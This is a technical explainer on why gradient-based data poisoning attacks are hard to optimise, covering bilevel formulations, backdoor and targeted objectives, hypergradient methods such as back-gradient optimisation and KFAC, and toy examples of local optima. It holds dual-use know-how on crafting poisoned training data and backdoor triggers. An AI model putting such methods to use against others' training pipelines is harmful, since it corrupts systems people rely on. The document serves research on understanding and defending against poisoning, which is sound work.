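# Why gradient-based data poisoning attacks are hard to optimise

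## What does a data poisoning attack optimise?

Data poisoning means adding or altering samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker might want the model to make more mistakes overall, misclassify one particular photograph, or give a chosen answer whenever a small hidden mark appears in its input.

Attackers can poison training data because developers gather it from sources they do not control. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A user who keeps sending false corrections could gradually make the detector less accurate. Some attacks take little more than common sense to design. Goldblum, Tsipras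 and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary mail, so that after retraining the filter gives ordinary mail a higher spam score.

Gradient-based attacks replace such guesswork with calculus. The attacker defines a number that measures the damage and calculates how it would change if a poisoned sample (a training sample that the attacker has added or altered) changed slightly. The attacker then moves the sample in the direction that increases the damage, and repeats. In practice this often achieves very little, partly because of what the number measures and how it depends on the poisoned samples.

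### Training, and the problem built on top of it

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as w. A simple spam filter, for example, multiplies the count of each word by a weight, adds up the results and labels the message spam if the total is positive. The weights are its parameters. A loss function scores the model's answer on one labelled example, giving a low score to a confident right answer and a high score to a confident wrong one. L(D, w) is the average loss on a dataset D, and training searches for the parameters that minimise it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient, a list of the slopes of the loss in each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

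Let C be the clean training data, P the poison set (all the poisoned samples of one attack), and V some clean validation data that the attacker keeps aside to measure the damage. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general then has this problem:

maximise L(V, ŵ) over P, where ŵ minimises L(C ∪ P, w) over w.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses this form. The form is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem as its constraint. In the outer problem the attacker chooses P, and in the inner problem the victim trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The paper compares this to a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. The attacker is the leader, and has to foresee how the poison will affect the victim's training.

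P does not appear in L(V, ŵ), so changing a pixel in a poisoned image affects the damage only by changing the parameters that training produces. Accurately evaluating even one candidate poison set therefore requires a training run. The derivative the attacker needs, called the hypergradient, has to pass through the whole of training. Mei and Zhu (2015) point out in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time.

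The attacker must choose P within a budget, usually a cap on the number of poisoned samples, and within constraints on what each sample may contain. For example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and word counts must be non-negative whole numbers. Whole-number constraints are awkward for gradient-based methods because a gradient step may produce a count such as 2.37. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, allow fractional counts during optimisation and then round at random, so that 2.37 becomes 3 with probability 0.37 and 2 otherwise. They also add constraints to get past the victim's data filters, because a poisoned sample has no effect if the victim discards it before training.

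Labels are discrete and have no gradient, so attackers commonly copy a clean sample, flip its label, and then optimise only the features. Some researchers restrict the attacker further. In a clean-label attack, the attacker perturbs the features but an honest labeller supplies the label. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes both as weaker than an attack with free choice of features and labels. A failure under either restriction is less informative about what an unrestricted attacker could do.

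### Four objectives

The formula above describes an indiscriminate attack, which some authors call an availability attack. It aims to lower accuracy on test data in general, and its success is a matter of degree. Koh and his co-authors raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron email dataset from 3% to 24% by adding 3 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, with data filters in place. An attack that raised the error from 3% to only 4% would also have made some progress, and there is no agreed threshold for how large the increase must be to count as success.

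A targeted attack concerns one chosen input x, or a few, to which the attacker wants the model to give a false label y. In the formulation of Goldblum and colleagues the outer problem becomes:

minimise the loss of ŵ on the pair (x, y) over P.

An attack on a single input either succeeds or fails. The attacker normally also wants the model to keep working on everything else, so overall accuracy doesn't measure the attack's success. Other attacks fall between targeting one input and lowering overall accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a digit classifier read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while most other digits were hardly affected. Suya and colleagues discuss attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs.

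In a backdoor attack the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and a label y:

minimise the average loss of ŵ on pairs (x with trigger, y), for many inputs x, over P.

Success is the fraction of triggered inputs that the model labels y, provided that accuracy on ordinary inputs does not drop. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the deployed model's input, but may not need gradient-based optimisation. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in most backdoor attacks the attacker adds the trigger to training samples and changes their labels, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the label during training. A defender can therefore learn little about these simple backdoors from evidence that gradient-based search is hard.

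The last objective takes a detour. In a model-targeted attack the attacker first picks a set of bad parameters b, and then looks for poisoned samples that make training produce them:

minimise the distance between ŵ and b over P.

In the narrow sense, an attack succeeds to the extent that the trained model is close to b. Whether it does any harm depends on how well the attacker chose b, and an attack that reaches a poorly chosen b exactly can still be useless. The distance can be measured between parameters, but Suya and his co-authors use the largest gap in loss between the two models on any possible sample, so that two models count as close when they behave alike.

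### The loss stands in for the error

Victims care about the error rate, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong. An attacker cannot follow the gradient of the error rate, because a small change in the parameters usually flips no prediction and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Attackers use a smoother loss instead. For support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with a margin on each side, this is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). Here m is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size grows with the sample's distance from the boundary.

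Using hinge loss in place of error rate can mislead an attacker. Suppose one poison set produces a model that classifies nine of ten validation samples correctly, with m ≥ 1, and one incorrectly, with m = −20. Its average hinge loss is 2.1 and its error rate is 10%. Another poison set produces a model that classifies five correctly, with m ≥ 1, and five incorrectly, with m = −0.1. Its average hinge loss is only 0.55, but its error rate is 50%. An attacker who maximises hinge loss will prefer the first poison set, although the second causes five times as many errors.

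How much this matters varies. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed the hinge loss and the error for every position of one poisoned point in a two-dimensional toy problem, and the loss followed the error well. That result may not hold for other problems. Some attacks also replace the loss on V with the victim's training loss on C ∪ P and maximise that, which makes the problem much easier to handle. Lu and colleagues object that the training loss need not reflect the effect on test data.

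### Counting the poison

Two measures of the amount of poison are easy to confuse. The poisoning ratio ε is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share λ is the number of poisoned samples divided by all training samples. When the attacker adds samples, λ = ε/(1 + ε). The difference hardly matters at small values. For example, three poisoned samples per 100 clean ones give ε = 3% and λ = 3/103, or about 2.9%. But at ε = 100%, where there is as much poison as clean data, λ is 50%.

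The share is the natural quantity inside the training problem, because the average loss on the combined data splits into two weighted parts:

L(C ∪ P, w) = (1 − λ) L(C, w) + λ L(P, w).

When λ is 2.9%, the clean data have 97.1% of the weight in training. The poisoned samples need large gradients to offset their small weight, but the constraints on features and labels can limit how large those gradients get.

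If the attacker alters 3 of 100 existing samples instead of adding new ones, the training set still has 100 members, so λ is exactly 3% and ε is 3/97, or about 3.1%. The victim also loses three clean samples. Suya and his co-authors note that changing or removing existing data typically takes administrative control of the system, whereas anyone may be able to contribute new data. If the attacker alters the whole training set, λ is 100%. Research on "unlearnable examples" studies this case, mostly as a way for people to protect their own data by perturbing it before release so that nobody else can train a useful model on it.

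### Hills, hollows and level ground

The loss is like a landscape in which each location is a choice of parameters and the height is the loss. The problem is convex if the landscape is a single smooth bowl, where a straight line between any two points on the surface never passes below it. Someone walking downhill in this bowl will reach the bottom even if they can feel only the slope underfoot. A landscape with many hollows is non-convex, and the same walker may end up in a shallow hollow when a far deeper one lies over the next ridge. The bottom of that shallow hollow is a local optimum, meaning that no small step from it lowers the loss. A stationary point is anywhere the ground is level, including the bottoms of hollows, the tops of hills, passes between hills, and flat plains.

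A poisoning attack involves two landscapes. The victim descends the one just described, while the attacker tries to climb another, where a location is the content of the poison set and height is the damage after training. A convex inner problem helps the attacker a good deal. Every stationary point of training is then a best solution, so the attacker can replace "the victim trains to the minimum" with the simpler condition "the gradient of the training loss is zero". The outer problem can still be non-convex. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, yet Biggio and his co-authors found that the attacker's objective is non-convex even with a single poisoned point. Their landscape also has flat regions. If the poisoned point moves to a place where the machine already classifies it correctly and outside the margin, it stops influencing the boundary, so small movements change nothing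 and the search halts.

### From one bad point to neural networks

In the 2012 attack on support vector machines, one optimised poisoned sample nevertheless raised the victim's error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The victim trained on 100 images of two handwritten digits, so ε was 1%. These figures come from selected example runs on very small training sets, and results varied a lot between random draws of the data.

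Mei and Zhu turned the idea into a general framework in 2015. Their method covers any learner with a suitably regular convex training problem, as long as the attacker can change the data continuously. In one demonstration, the attacker wanted a classifier of wine quality to rely on alcohol content alone. The method brought the classifier to the intended parameters with an effort of 370, a measure of total change to the data, compared with 515 for a simple rule of thumb. The attacker could alter the features of every wine in the training set, so it was not limited to a few poisoned examples.

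Muñoz-González and his co-authors extended gradient-based poisoning to neural networks in 2017, using a way to differentiate through training that needs less computation. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the spam detection error of a small network with one hidden layer of ten units rose to as much as 25%. They then attacked a convolutional network, a type of deep network for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. Ten poisoned samples among 1,000 clean ones barely changed its error, but the same number raised the error of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%.

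Attacks with larger budgets and better algorithms still had little effect. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) report that their own earlier attack reduced a three-layer convolutional network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 percentage points at ε = 3%. They ask whether such attacks are badly optimised or face some intrinsic obstacle.

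### Four ways to fail

That question can be split further, because an attack can fail for at least four reasons and the victim's test accuracy is much the same in each case.

The attacker rarely computes the hypergradient exactly. Muñoz-González and his co-authors warn that the classical formula loses precision when training stops short of the true minimum, as it always does to some extent. Steps along an inaccurate gradient may not increase the attacker's objective. Computing the gradient more accurately would help with this, but taking more steps would not.

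Even with a correct gradient, the search can end in a bad local optimum. The damage rises, then levels off far below what another poison set of the same size could achieve. Suya and his co-authors think this often happens to gradient-based attacks. One sign is that different starting samples lead to very different final damage.

The attacker may also seek an unreachable target. For some parameters, no allowed poison set of the given size can make training converge there, so no algorithm will find one. The attack can then succeed only with more poison, looser constraints or an easier target.

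Finally, the victim's real training may not match the training that the attacker simulated. The attacker often has to work on a surrogate model, trained to stand in for the victim's, and may guess the architecture, data or settings wrongly. The poison set then damages the simulated model but has little or no effect on the real one. Muñoz-González and his co-authors optimised poisoned digits against logistic regression, and found that they had no effect on the convolutional network.

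## How is a gradient computed through the victim's training?

The hypergradient has two parts. The first, how the damage depends on the trained parameters, is easy to calculate because training software computes gradients of that kind at every step. The second, how those parameters depend on a poisoned sample, is much harder to calculate because training may take thousands of steps to produce them.

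### Differentiating the end point

The classical method, implicit differentiation, ignores the training steps and uses only the fact that they end at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. If p denotes the features of one poisoned sample and ŵ the parameters that training produces, then the gradient of L(C ∪ P, w) with respect to w is zero at w = ŵ. This holds for every value of p, provided that the victim retrains each time p changes.

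Now suppose the attacker changes p slightly. The landscape tilts a little, so the gradient at the old minimum is no longer zero, and the parameters have to move until it is zero again. Two tables of derivatives describe this. M contains the change in each component of the training gradient when one feature of p changes and the parameters stay fixed. H, the Hessian, contains the change in each component when one parameter changes and p stays fixed. The two effects must cancel:

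M + H (dŵ/dp) = 0, which gives dŵ/dp = −H⁻¹M.

The chain rule does the rest. If g is the gradient of the validation loss L(V, w) at ŵ, the hypergradient is

−gᵀH⁻¹M.

The attacker moves p a small step along the gradient, puts p back into the allowed range if necessary, retrains the model, and repeats until the damage stops rising. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this loop as the standard form of gradient-based poisoning up to 2017.

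Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which estimates the average of 100 numbers by minimising the average of (w − x)²/2, and one of those numbers, p, is poisoned. Then H = 1 and M = −1/100, so the formula gives dŵ/dp = 0.01. This is correct, because raising one of 100 numbers by 1 raises their average by 0.01. If the average is 5 and the only validation point is 4, then g = 1 and the hypergradient is also 0.01. The 1/100 in M is the poisoned number's share of the training set, so in a set of a million numbers the effect would be 10,000 times smaller.

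Most of the difficulty comes from the Hessian, H, which measures the curvature of the training loss. H⁻¹ multiplies by 1/h in a direction where the curvature is h, so a small push from the poison moves the parameters furthest in the directions where the loss is nearly flat. An attacker who gets these directions wrong can get much of the hypergradient wrong.

### When the formula fails

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) gives two conditions for the formula. The training loss must be twice continuously differentiable, and the Hessian at the minimum must be invertible. Together, these conditions ensure that no other minimum lies right next to this one. Training must also reach the minimum.

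Requiring the Hessian H to be invertible is a strong assumption. Suppose two words always appear together in the mail that trains a spam filter. Only the sum of their weights affects the training loss, so many pairs of weights give the same loss. The loss is then lowest along a flat valley instead of at a single point, so H has no inverse and dŵ/dp has no definite value. The damage can still depend on which pair the victim ends up with, because the two words may appear separately in the validation mail.

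A small change in the poison may even make the damage jump. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) studies bilevel problems whose inner problem is convex but can have many solutions, and warns that the outer objective can then be discontinuous. For example, suppose the attacker controls p and the victim chooses w between −1 and 1 to minimise pw. The solution is w = −1 for any positive p and w = 1 for any negative p, so it jumps as p crosses zero and is constant everywhere else. An attacker at p = 0.5 therefore computes a derivative of zero for w, even though lowering p below zero would move w from −1 to 1.

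Solla and Royset add small regularising terms to the inner problem to make its solution unique and continuous. In the minimal case, adding βw²/2 replaces the jump with a ramp of slope −1/β from p = −β to p = β. The derivative then exists everywhere except at the two ends of the ramp, but it is still zero outside the ramp and, for small β, very large in magnitude on it. They prove that, under local conditions, a method that samples gradients at nearby points and gradually removes the regularisation converges to stationary points of the original problem, though these may still be poor attacks.

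Even when the solution is unique, it may not be differentiable with respect to the data. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers road traffic models whose parameters must respect physical limits. If a constraint prevents the parameters from reducing the training loss further, the training gradient at the solution is not zero, so the first line of the derivation above does not hold. The solution usually still changes continuously with the data, but its slope can change abruptly when a constraint starts or stops binding.

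In their illustration, the victim picks the smallest w that is at least p and at least −p, so ŵ = |p|. The attacker wants to maximise p + 2ŵ with p between −1 and 1. This objective has no derivative at p = 0, because it rises at a rate of 3 to the right and 1 to the left. Wang and his co-authors compute these one-sided slopes, called semi-derivatives, by solving a small auxiliary optimisation problem, and then move in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. This helps only at p = 0. From p = −0.01, following either the semi-derivatives or the ordinary gradient leads left and ends with an objective of 1, although p = 1 gives 3.

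They tested the method on a support vector machine that predicts lane changes from two features, a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. The attacker wanted to make the two weights, originally −7.64 and −13.34, equal. The method achieved this by slightly changing four existing samples. An ordinary gradient-based attack progressed more slowly and stopped after a few iterations, well short of the target. This is one small experiment, but it shows that kinks can stop a gradient-based search even when a solution exists.

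Wang and colleagues also prove that their method converges to any attainable target. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex in the data, and they argue that squared distance to the target parameters meets this condition. But squared distance is convex in the parameters, which doesn't make it convex in the data. In their example, a target of ŵ = 1 gives the objective (|p| − 1)², which is not convex because it has a local maximum at p = 0 between two minima. The guarantee therefore covers fewer attacks than they suggest.

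Neural networks also pose a problem because their training stops short of the minimum, where the gradient would be zero, and the curvature at the stopping point may be negative in some directions. In those directions, the factor 1/h has the wrong sign, so the formula predicts that the parameters will move the opposite way from gradient descent. Muñoz-González and his co-authors concluded that implicit differentiation was impractical for deep networks because training them precisely enough would take too much computation.

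### Solving for one vector

Even where the formula is valid, the Hessian is usually too big to store and invert. The convolutional network that Muñoz-González and his co-authors attacked in 2017 has more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has over 200 billion entries and would need about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. The time needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

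The attacker can avoid computing H⁻¹ by solving Hv = g for the vector v. The hypergradient is then −vᵀM. The same v works for every poisoned sample, because only M differs between them. The conjugate gradient method finds v iteratively, and each iteration requires the product of H with some vector z. The attacker can approximate this product without constructing H. They compute the training gradient at ŵ and again a tiny step away in the direction of z, subtract the first from the second, and divide by the size of the step.

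The number of improvements needed depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. When the ratio is large, the problem is called ill-conditioned, and a few improvements leave v far from the solution. The method may also fail to converge if H has negative curvature in some direction.

Influence functions use the same calculation. An influence function estimates how the loss on some input would change if one training sample had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. The estimate is −gᵀH⁻¹s, where g is now the gradient of the loss on that input and s is the gradient of the training sample's own loss. Differentiating this estimate with respect to the sample's features gives the hypergradient again, up to a factor for the sample's share of the data. Koh and Liang used this method in an early attack on deep networks, also from 2017. According to Muñoz-González and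 his co-authors, the attack froze all the layers of a network except the last and poisoned a logistic regression trained on their output. That makes the inner problem convex, but the attack then provides little evidence about a victim that trains every layer.

There are two reasons to distrust influence estimates for a network that trains every layer. The first is that they extrapolate from an infinitesimal change. The resulting error can be minor for small poison sets. In the averaging example, if the clean numbers have mean zero and the attacker adds copies of x at a poisoning ratio ε, the influence function predicts a shift of εx, while the true shift is λx. At ε = 3%, the predicted shift is 0.03x and the true shift is 0.029x. The error may be larger in a deep network because the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

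The other reason is damping. Since H is often close to singular, practitioners add a small constant δ to the curvature in every direction before inverting, which changes the factor 1/h to 1/(h + δ). With δ = 0.001, the estimate is 91% of the true response where h = 0.01, but only 9% where h = 0.0001. The damped formula is correct for training with an added quadratic penalty, of strength δ, on moving the parameters away from their present values. Its estimate can therefore differ from the result of real retraining even if the attacker solves the equations exactly.

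### Differentiating a run of training

Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and his co-authors brought to poisoning in 2017, drops the assumption that training reaches a minimum. The attacker simulates T steps of gradient descent and differentiates those steps. Each step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (training gradient at w(t)),

where η is the step size. If S(t) is the derivative of w(t) with respect to the poisoned sample, then

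S(t+1) = (I − ηH(t)) S(t) − ηM(t).

Here I is the identity matrix, and H(t) and M(t) are the earlier tables evaluated at step t. The term with M(t) is the sample's direct effect on this step. The other term carries forward the sample's effect on earlier steps, reduced according to the curvature.

S(t) has a row for every parameter and a column for every feature, so computing it forwards takes a lot of computation. Working backwards with a single vector a takes less. The attacker starts with a = g at the end of the run. At each step, in reverse order, the attacker adds −ηaᵀM(t) to a running total and then replaces a with (I − ηH(t))a. When the attacker gets back to the start, the total is the hypergradient. The procedure requires no inverse and no unique minimum, and its running time is proportional to T.

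Memory is the main obstacle, because the backward pass uses the parameters from every training step. Storing them takes about 4.4 terabytes for a model with 110 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. Back-gradient optimisation instead reconstructs them by running gradient descent in reverse. Undoing a step exactly would require the gradient at the earlier point, which is the point the attacker is trying to recover, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later point. For a quadratic loss with curvature h and learning rate η, each reversed step then introduces a relative error of (ηh)², which is 0.01% at ηh = 0.01 but 25% at ηh = 0.5.

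The method worked on small models. Muñoz-González and his co-authors trained spam filters on 100 emails, added up to 20 poisoned ones, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. When 15% of the training data was poisoned, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. On a dataset of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the error of logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits.

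Their attack on the convolutional network barely changed its error. It used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker optimised ten poisoned samples one at a time, going through the set twice. The finished samples looked the same as the originals, unlike those made for logistic regression. Muñoz-González and his co-authors suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this. A hypergradient that was too small or pointed the wrong way would also leave the samples almost unchanged, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Goldblum and colleagues overlooked this test when they later wrote that the 2017 study applied the method only to a single-layer network.

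### What a short run leaves out

The 2017 attacks simulated between 60 and 200 training steps. Muñoz-González et al. argued that short runs give accurate gradients, but the accuracy depends on the curvature of the training loss.

Take an inner loss of h(w − x)²/2, where the attacker controls x. Full training gives ŵ = x, so the true derivative of ŵ with respect to x is 1. Gradient descent from w = 0 multiplies the remaining distance to x by (1 − ηh) at each step. After T steps,

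w(T) = [1 − (1 − ηh)^T] x,

and the derivative is 1 − (1 − ηh)^T. With T = 100 this is 63% of the true value if ηh = 0.01, but only 9.5% if ηh = 0.001.

With one parameter, the attacker could make up for this by taking larger steps, but with several parameters the direction is wrong as well. Suppose two parameters have these two curvatures, the attacker controls a separate x for each, and the damage is w₁ + w₂. The true hypergradient is (1, 1). The truncated one is (0.63, 0.095), which points about 36 degrees away from it.

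The computed gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose a single x pulls both parameters, and the damage is 2w₂ − w₁, where w₂ is the parameter in the flatter direction. The true derivative is 2 − 1 = 1, so the attacker should increase x. After 100 training steps, the computed derivative is 2 × 0.095 − 0.63 = −0.44, so the attacker decreases x and makes the attack worse, whatever the attacker's step size. The sign becomes correct only after roughly 700 training steps.

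A truncated hypergradient is the exact derivative of the truncated run, apart from reversal errors. If the victim also stops after 100 steps from the same starting point, it is the right gradient to use. The error arises because victims normally train for much longer. MetaPoison, a later targeted attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe, depends less on one short run because it unrolls from surrogate models at many stages of training. It worked on realistic networks but needed numerous GPUs. An attacker can also avoid truncation by differentiating through the full run, as the REPLAY algorithm of 2025 does.

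### Approximating the curvature instead

Truncation affects implicit differentiation too. Many bilevel methods approximate H⁻¹ by the first few terms of an infinite sum called the Neumann series:

H⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

Liao and colleagues show that unrolling gradient descent from the minimum produces exactly this sum, with one term for each step. Keeping only the first T terms of the series therefore gives the same fraction, 1 − (1 − ηh)^T, of the true response. Some methods keep only the first term, which is equivalent to treating the curvature as equal in all directions.

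Liao and his co-authors replace the series with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which ignores interactions between a network's layers. KFAC approximates each layer's curvature using two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. KFAC combines them with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small ones have two million between them. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert their Kronecker product. Grosse and colleagues had already used KFAC for influence functions in large language models in 2023, but an attacker has to repeat the calculation at every step of the search.

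Liao and his co-authors compared the approximations on linear regression with 100 random data points, where they could calculate the true inverse. Ten iterations of conjugate gradient gave a relative error of 0.06% with 10 parameters and 7.8% with 500. Over the same range, the error of a 20-term Neumann series rose from 2.2% to 24%, while KFAC's stayed at 0.76%. The comparison favours KFAC, because its structure matches the Hessian exactly for linear models with squared loss, but it does show how quickly the other two lose accuracy when there are more parameters than data points.

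The advantage was smaller on a large network. Liao and his co-authors used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to learn which examples in a noisily labelled training set should be given weight. This is also a bilevel problem, though not an attack. On one dataset of questions, when they trained only the last layer, KFAC reached 77.6% accuracy and a method that ignores curvature reached 62.9%. When they trained all twelve layers, KFAC reached 63.7% and the other method 59.8%. In the twelve-layer case, KFAC took 1,988 seconds, conjugate gradient took 4,610 and a ten-term Neumann series took 8,729.

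Liao and his co-authors then tried poisoning, at ε = 3%. They started from the 2022 attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu and replaced its Hessian-based solver with KFAC. The attacker trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into poisoned samples, and updated the simulated victim 20 times for each update of the generator. The victim then retrained on the clean and poisoned data. They also ran BOME, a bilevel method that avoids second derivatives, and simple label flipping. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, and the attacker's computing time in hours. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

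| Victim | Clean accuracy | Hessian-based solver | KFAC | BOME | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

With the same amount of poison, the new solver did 1.7 to 2.7 times as much damage as the older attack, in 29% to 57% of the time. The older attack therefore did much less damage than 3% poison can do to these victims, probably partly because of how it computed the hypergradient. The results don't prove that KFAC's hypergradient was closer to the true one, since Liao and his co-authors measured the error of the inverse only for linear regression. KFAC might instead have helped by making the search more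 stable. The victims were also weak by current standards. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers and started at 64% accuracy, while an ordinary modern network in the same paper reached 92% on the same photographs.

A further experiment, on unlearnable examples, calls into question whether the hypergradient is worth computing. Here the attacker could slightly perturb every training image. A convolutional network trained on clean images reached 86.9% accuracy. Perturbations optimised with conjugate gradient reduced this to 57.3% after 11.5 hours of computation, and KFAC reduced it to 23.0% after 3.8 hours. A much simpler method, which perturbs the images to make the training loss small so that the model has little to learn, reduced it to 21.8% in under half an hour. Liao et al. allowed each pixel to change by up to 25/255, because most of the bilevel methods failed to do significant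 damage with a tighter limit.

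## Why does the search for poisoned points get stuck?

An attacker who computes the hypergradient exactly can still end up in a poor local optimum. This can happen even with one clean point, one poisoned point and one parameter.

### A search with three endings

Suppose the victim fits a straight line through the origin, so the model's prediction for an input x is wx and the slope w is its only parameter. The clean data consist of the single point (1, 1), which a slope of 1 fits perfectly. The attacker adds a poisoned point (x, 1), choosing x between −3 and 3 but leaving the label at 1. The victim then minimises the sum of the squared errors,

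(w − 1)² + (wx − 1)².

For every x this is a parabola in w, with its only minimum at

w = (1 + x)/(1 + x²).

Training is convex and has a unique solution, which the attacker can differentiate exactly. The attacker tries to maximise the loss on the clean point, (w − 1)², by gradient ascent in small steps, and the result depends on where the poisoned point starts.

| Starting position of x | Where the search stops | Trained slope w | Clean loss |
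|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 1.46 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.043 |
| Above 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Exactly 0 or 1 | It never moves | 1 | 0 |

At x = 0.41 the gradient is zero and every small move makes the attack worse, even though the best attack does 34 times as much damage.

The three hills correspond to three ways of spoiling the line. The poisoned point's error equals x²(w − 1/x)², so the trained slope is a weighted average of 1, with weight 1, and 1/x, with weight x². When x is between 0 and 1, the poisoned point makes the line steeper, but its weight is small. When x is above 1, it flattens the line, and when x is negative, it can tilt the line downwards. Moving between these regions takes the poisoned point through x = 0 or x = 1, where it does no damage, so a search that accepts only improvements stays in the region where it started.

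At x = 1, the poisoned point is an exact copy of the clean one, and the search fails for a different reason. Moving the point would change the model, since w falls at a rate of 0.5 as x increases. But w = 1 minimises the clean loss, so a tiny change in w has no first-order effect on the damage, and the hypergradient is zero. If the attacker measures damage on separate validation data, the gradient will rarely be exactly zero, because the clean model does not fit those data perfectly. The search can still be slow when it starts from correctly labelled copies of clean samples.

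### Starting positions and labels

A random start between −3 and 3 leads to the best attack half the time. Restarting helps a lot, since five independent starts would all miss it only 1 time in 32. Restarts are less effective for large poison sets. If each of ten poisoned points independently had an even chance of starting on the right hill, all ten would do so in about 1 of every 1,024 starts. This is only a rough illustration, because real poisoned points affect one another. An attack may also be good enough with most of its points on good hills.

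The choice of label can matter more than the choice of position. Suppose the attacker copies the clean point and changes its label from 1 to −1. The trained slope drops to 0 and the clean loss rises to 1 before any optimisation. Gradient ascent then moves the point from x = 1 to x = 2.41, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.46. For a line through the origin, the point (x, −1) has the same effect as (−x, 1), but gradient ascent from x = 1 cannot reach this maximum if the label stays at 1. Trying every combination of labels soon becomes impractical as the number of poisoned samples grows. With two possible labels, 20 samples have more than a million combinations.

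This helps explain why so many attacks start from copies with flipped labels. Biggio and colleagues warn against starting such a copy too close to the edge of the class whose label it carries, because it may then drift into a flat region of the landscape. When Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a classifier read 8s as 3s, they started only from copies of 3s and 8s with the two labels swapped, so they used their knowledge of the goal to choose the starting points.

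Biggio and his co-authors mapped the attacker's landscape for a two-dimensional toy problem, and their maps give some idea of how well such starts work. Against a linear classifier, the search moved the point to a corner of the allowed region, because the damage kept growing as the point moved outwards. Against a classifier with a curved boundary, the search found a peak that was also the position of highest classification error on the map.

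They conclude that gradient ascent "reliably identifies good local maxima". The maps support this only weakly, since they show one search path for each type of classifier, in two dimensions. Such a map isn't feasible for a digit image with 784 pixels. In the digit experiments, the optimised image raised the error far above the level caused by the flipped label alone. This shows that the search helped, but not how much more damage was possible.

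Their search also had to take many tiny steps. The gradient formula for a support vector machine holds only while the same training points determine the boundary, and the attacker does not know in advance how large a step can be before those points change. Small steps keep the gradient accurate, but they also prevent the search from jumping over a narrow valley by luck.

### Placing several points

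An attacker with more than one poisoned point can place them one at a time or together. Placing them one at a time is simpler, but the best position for a single point may no longer be best once the attacker adds others.

If the attacker adds a second poisoned point with label 1 to the example, the best pair has both points at x = −1.37 and gives a clean loss of 1.87. An attacker who places the points one at a time puts the first at −2.41, where it does the most damage alone. The best position for the second is then −1.56, which gives a loss of 1.75. The first point is now too far out. Moving it to −1.38 while keeping the second fixed raises the loss to 1.86, which recovers nearly all of the difference from the best pair.

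Biggio and his co-authors placed points one after another and left simultaneous placement to later work. Muñoz-González and his co-authors recommend making several passes over the poison set, changing one point at a time. This corrects mistakes like the one above, but it can still stop at a poison set that only moving several points together would improve.

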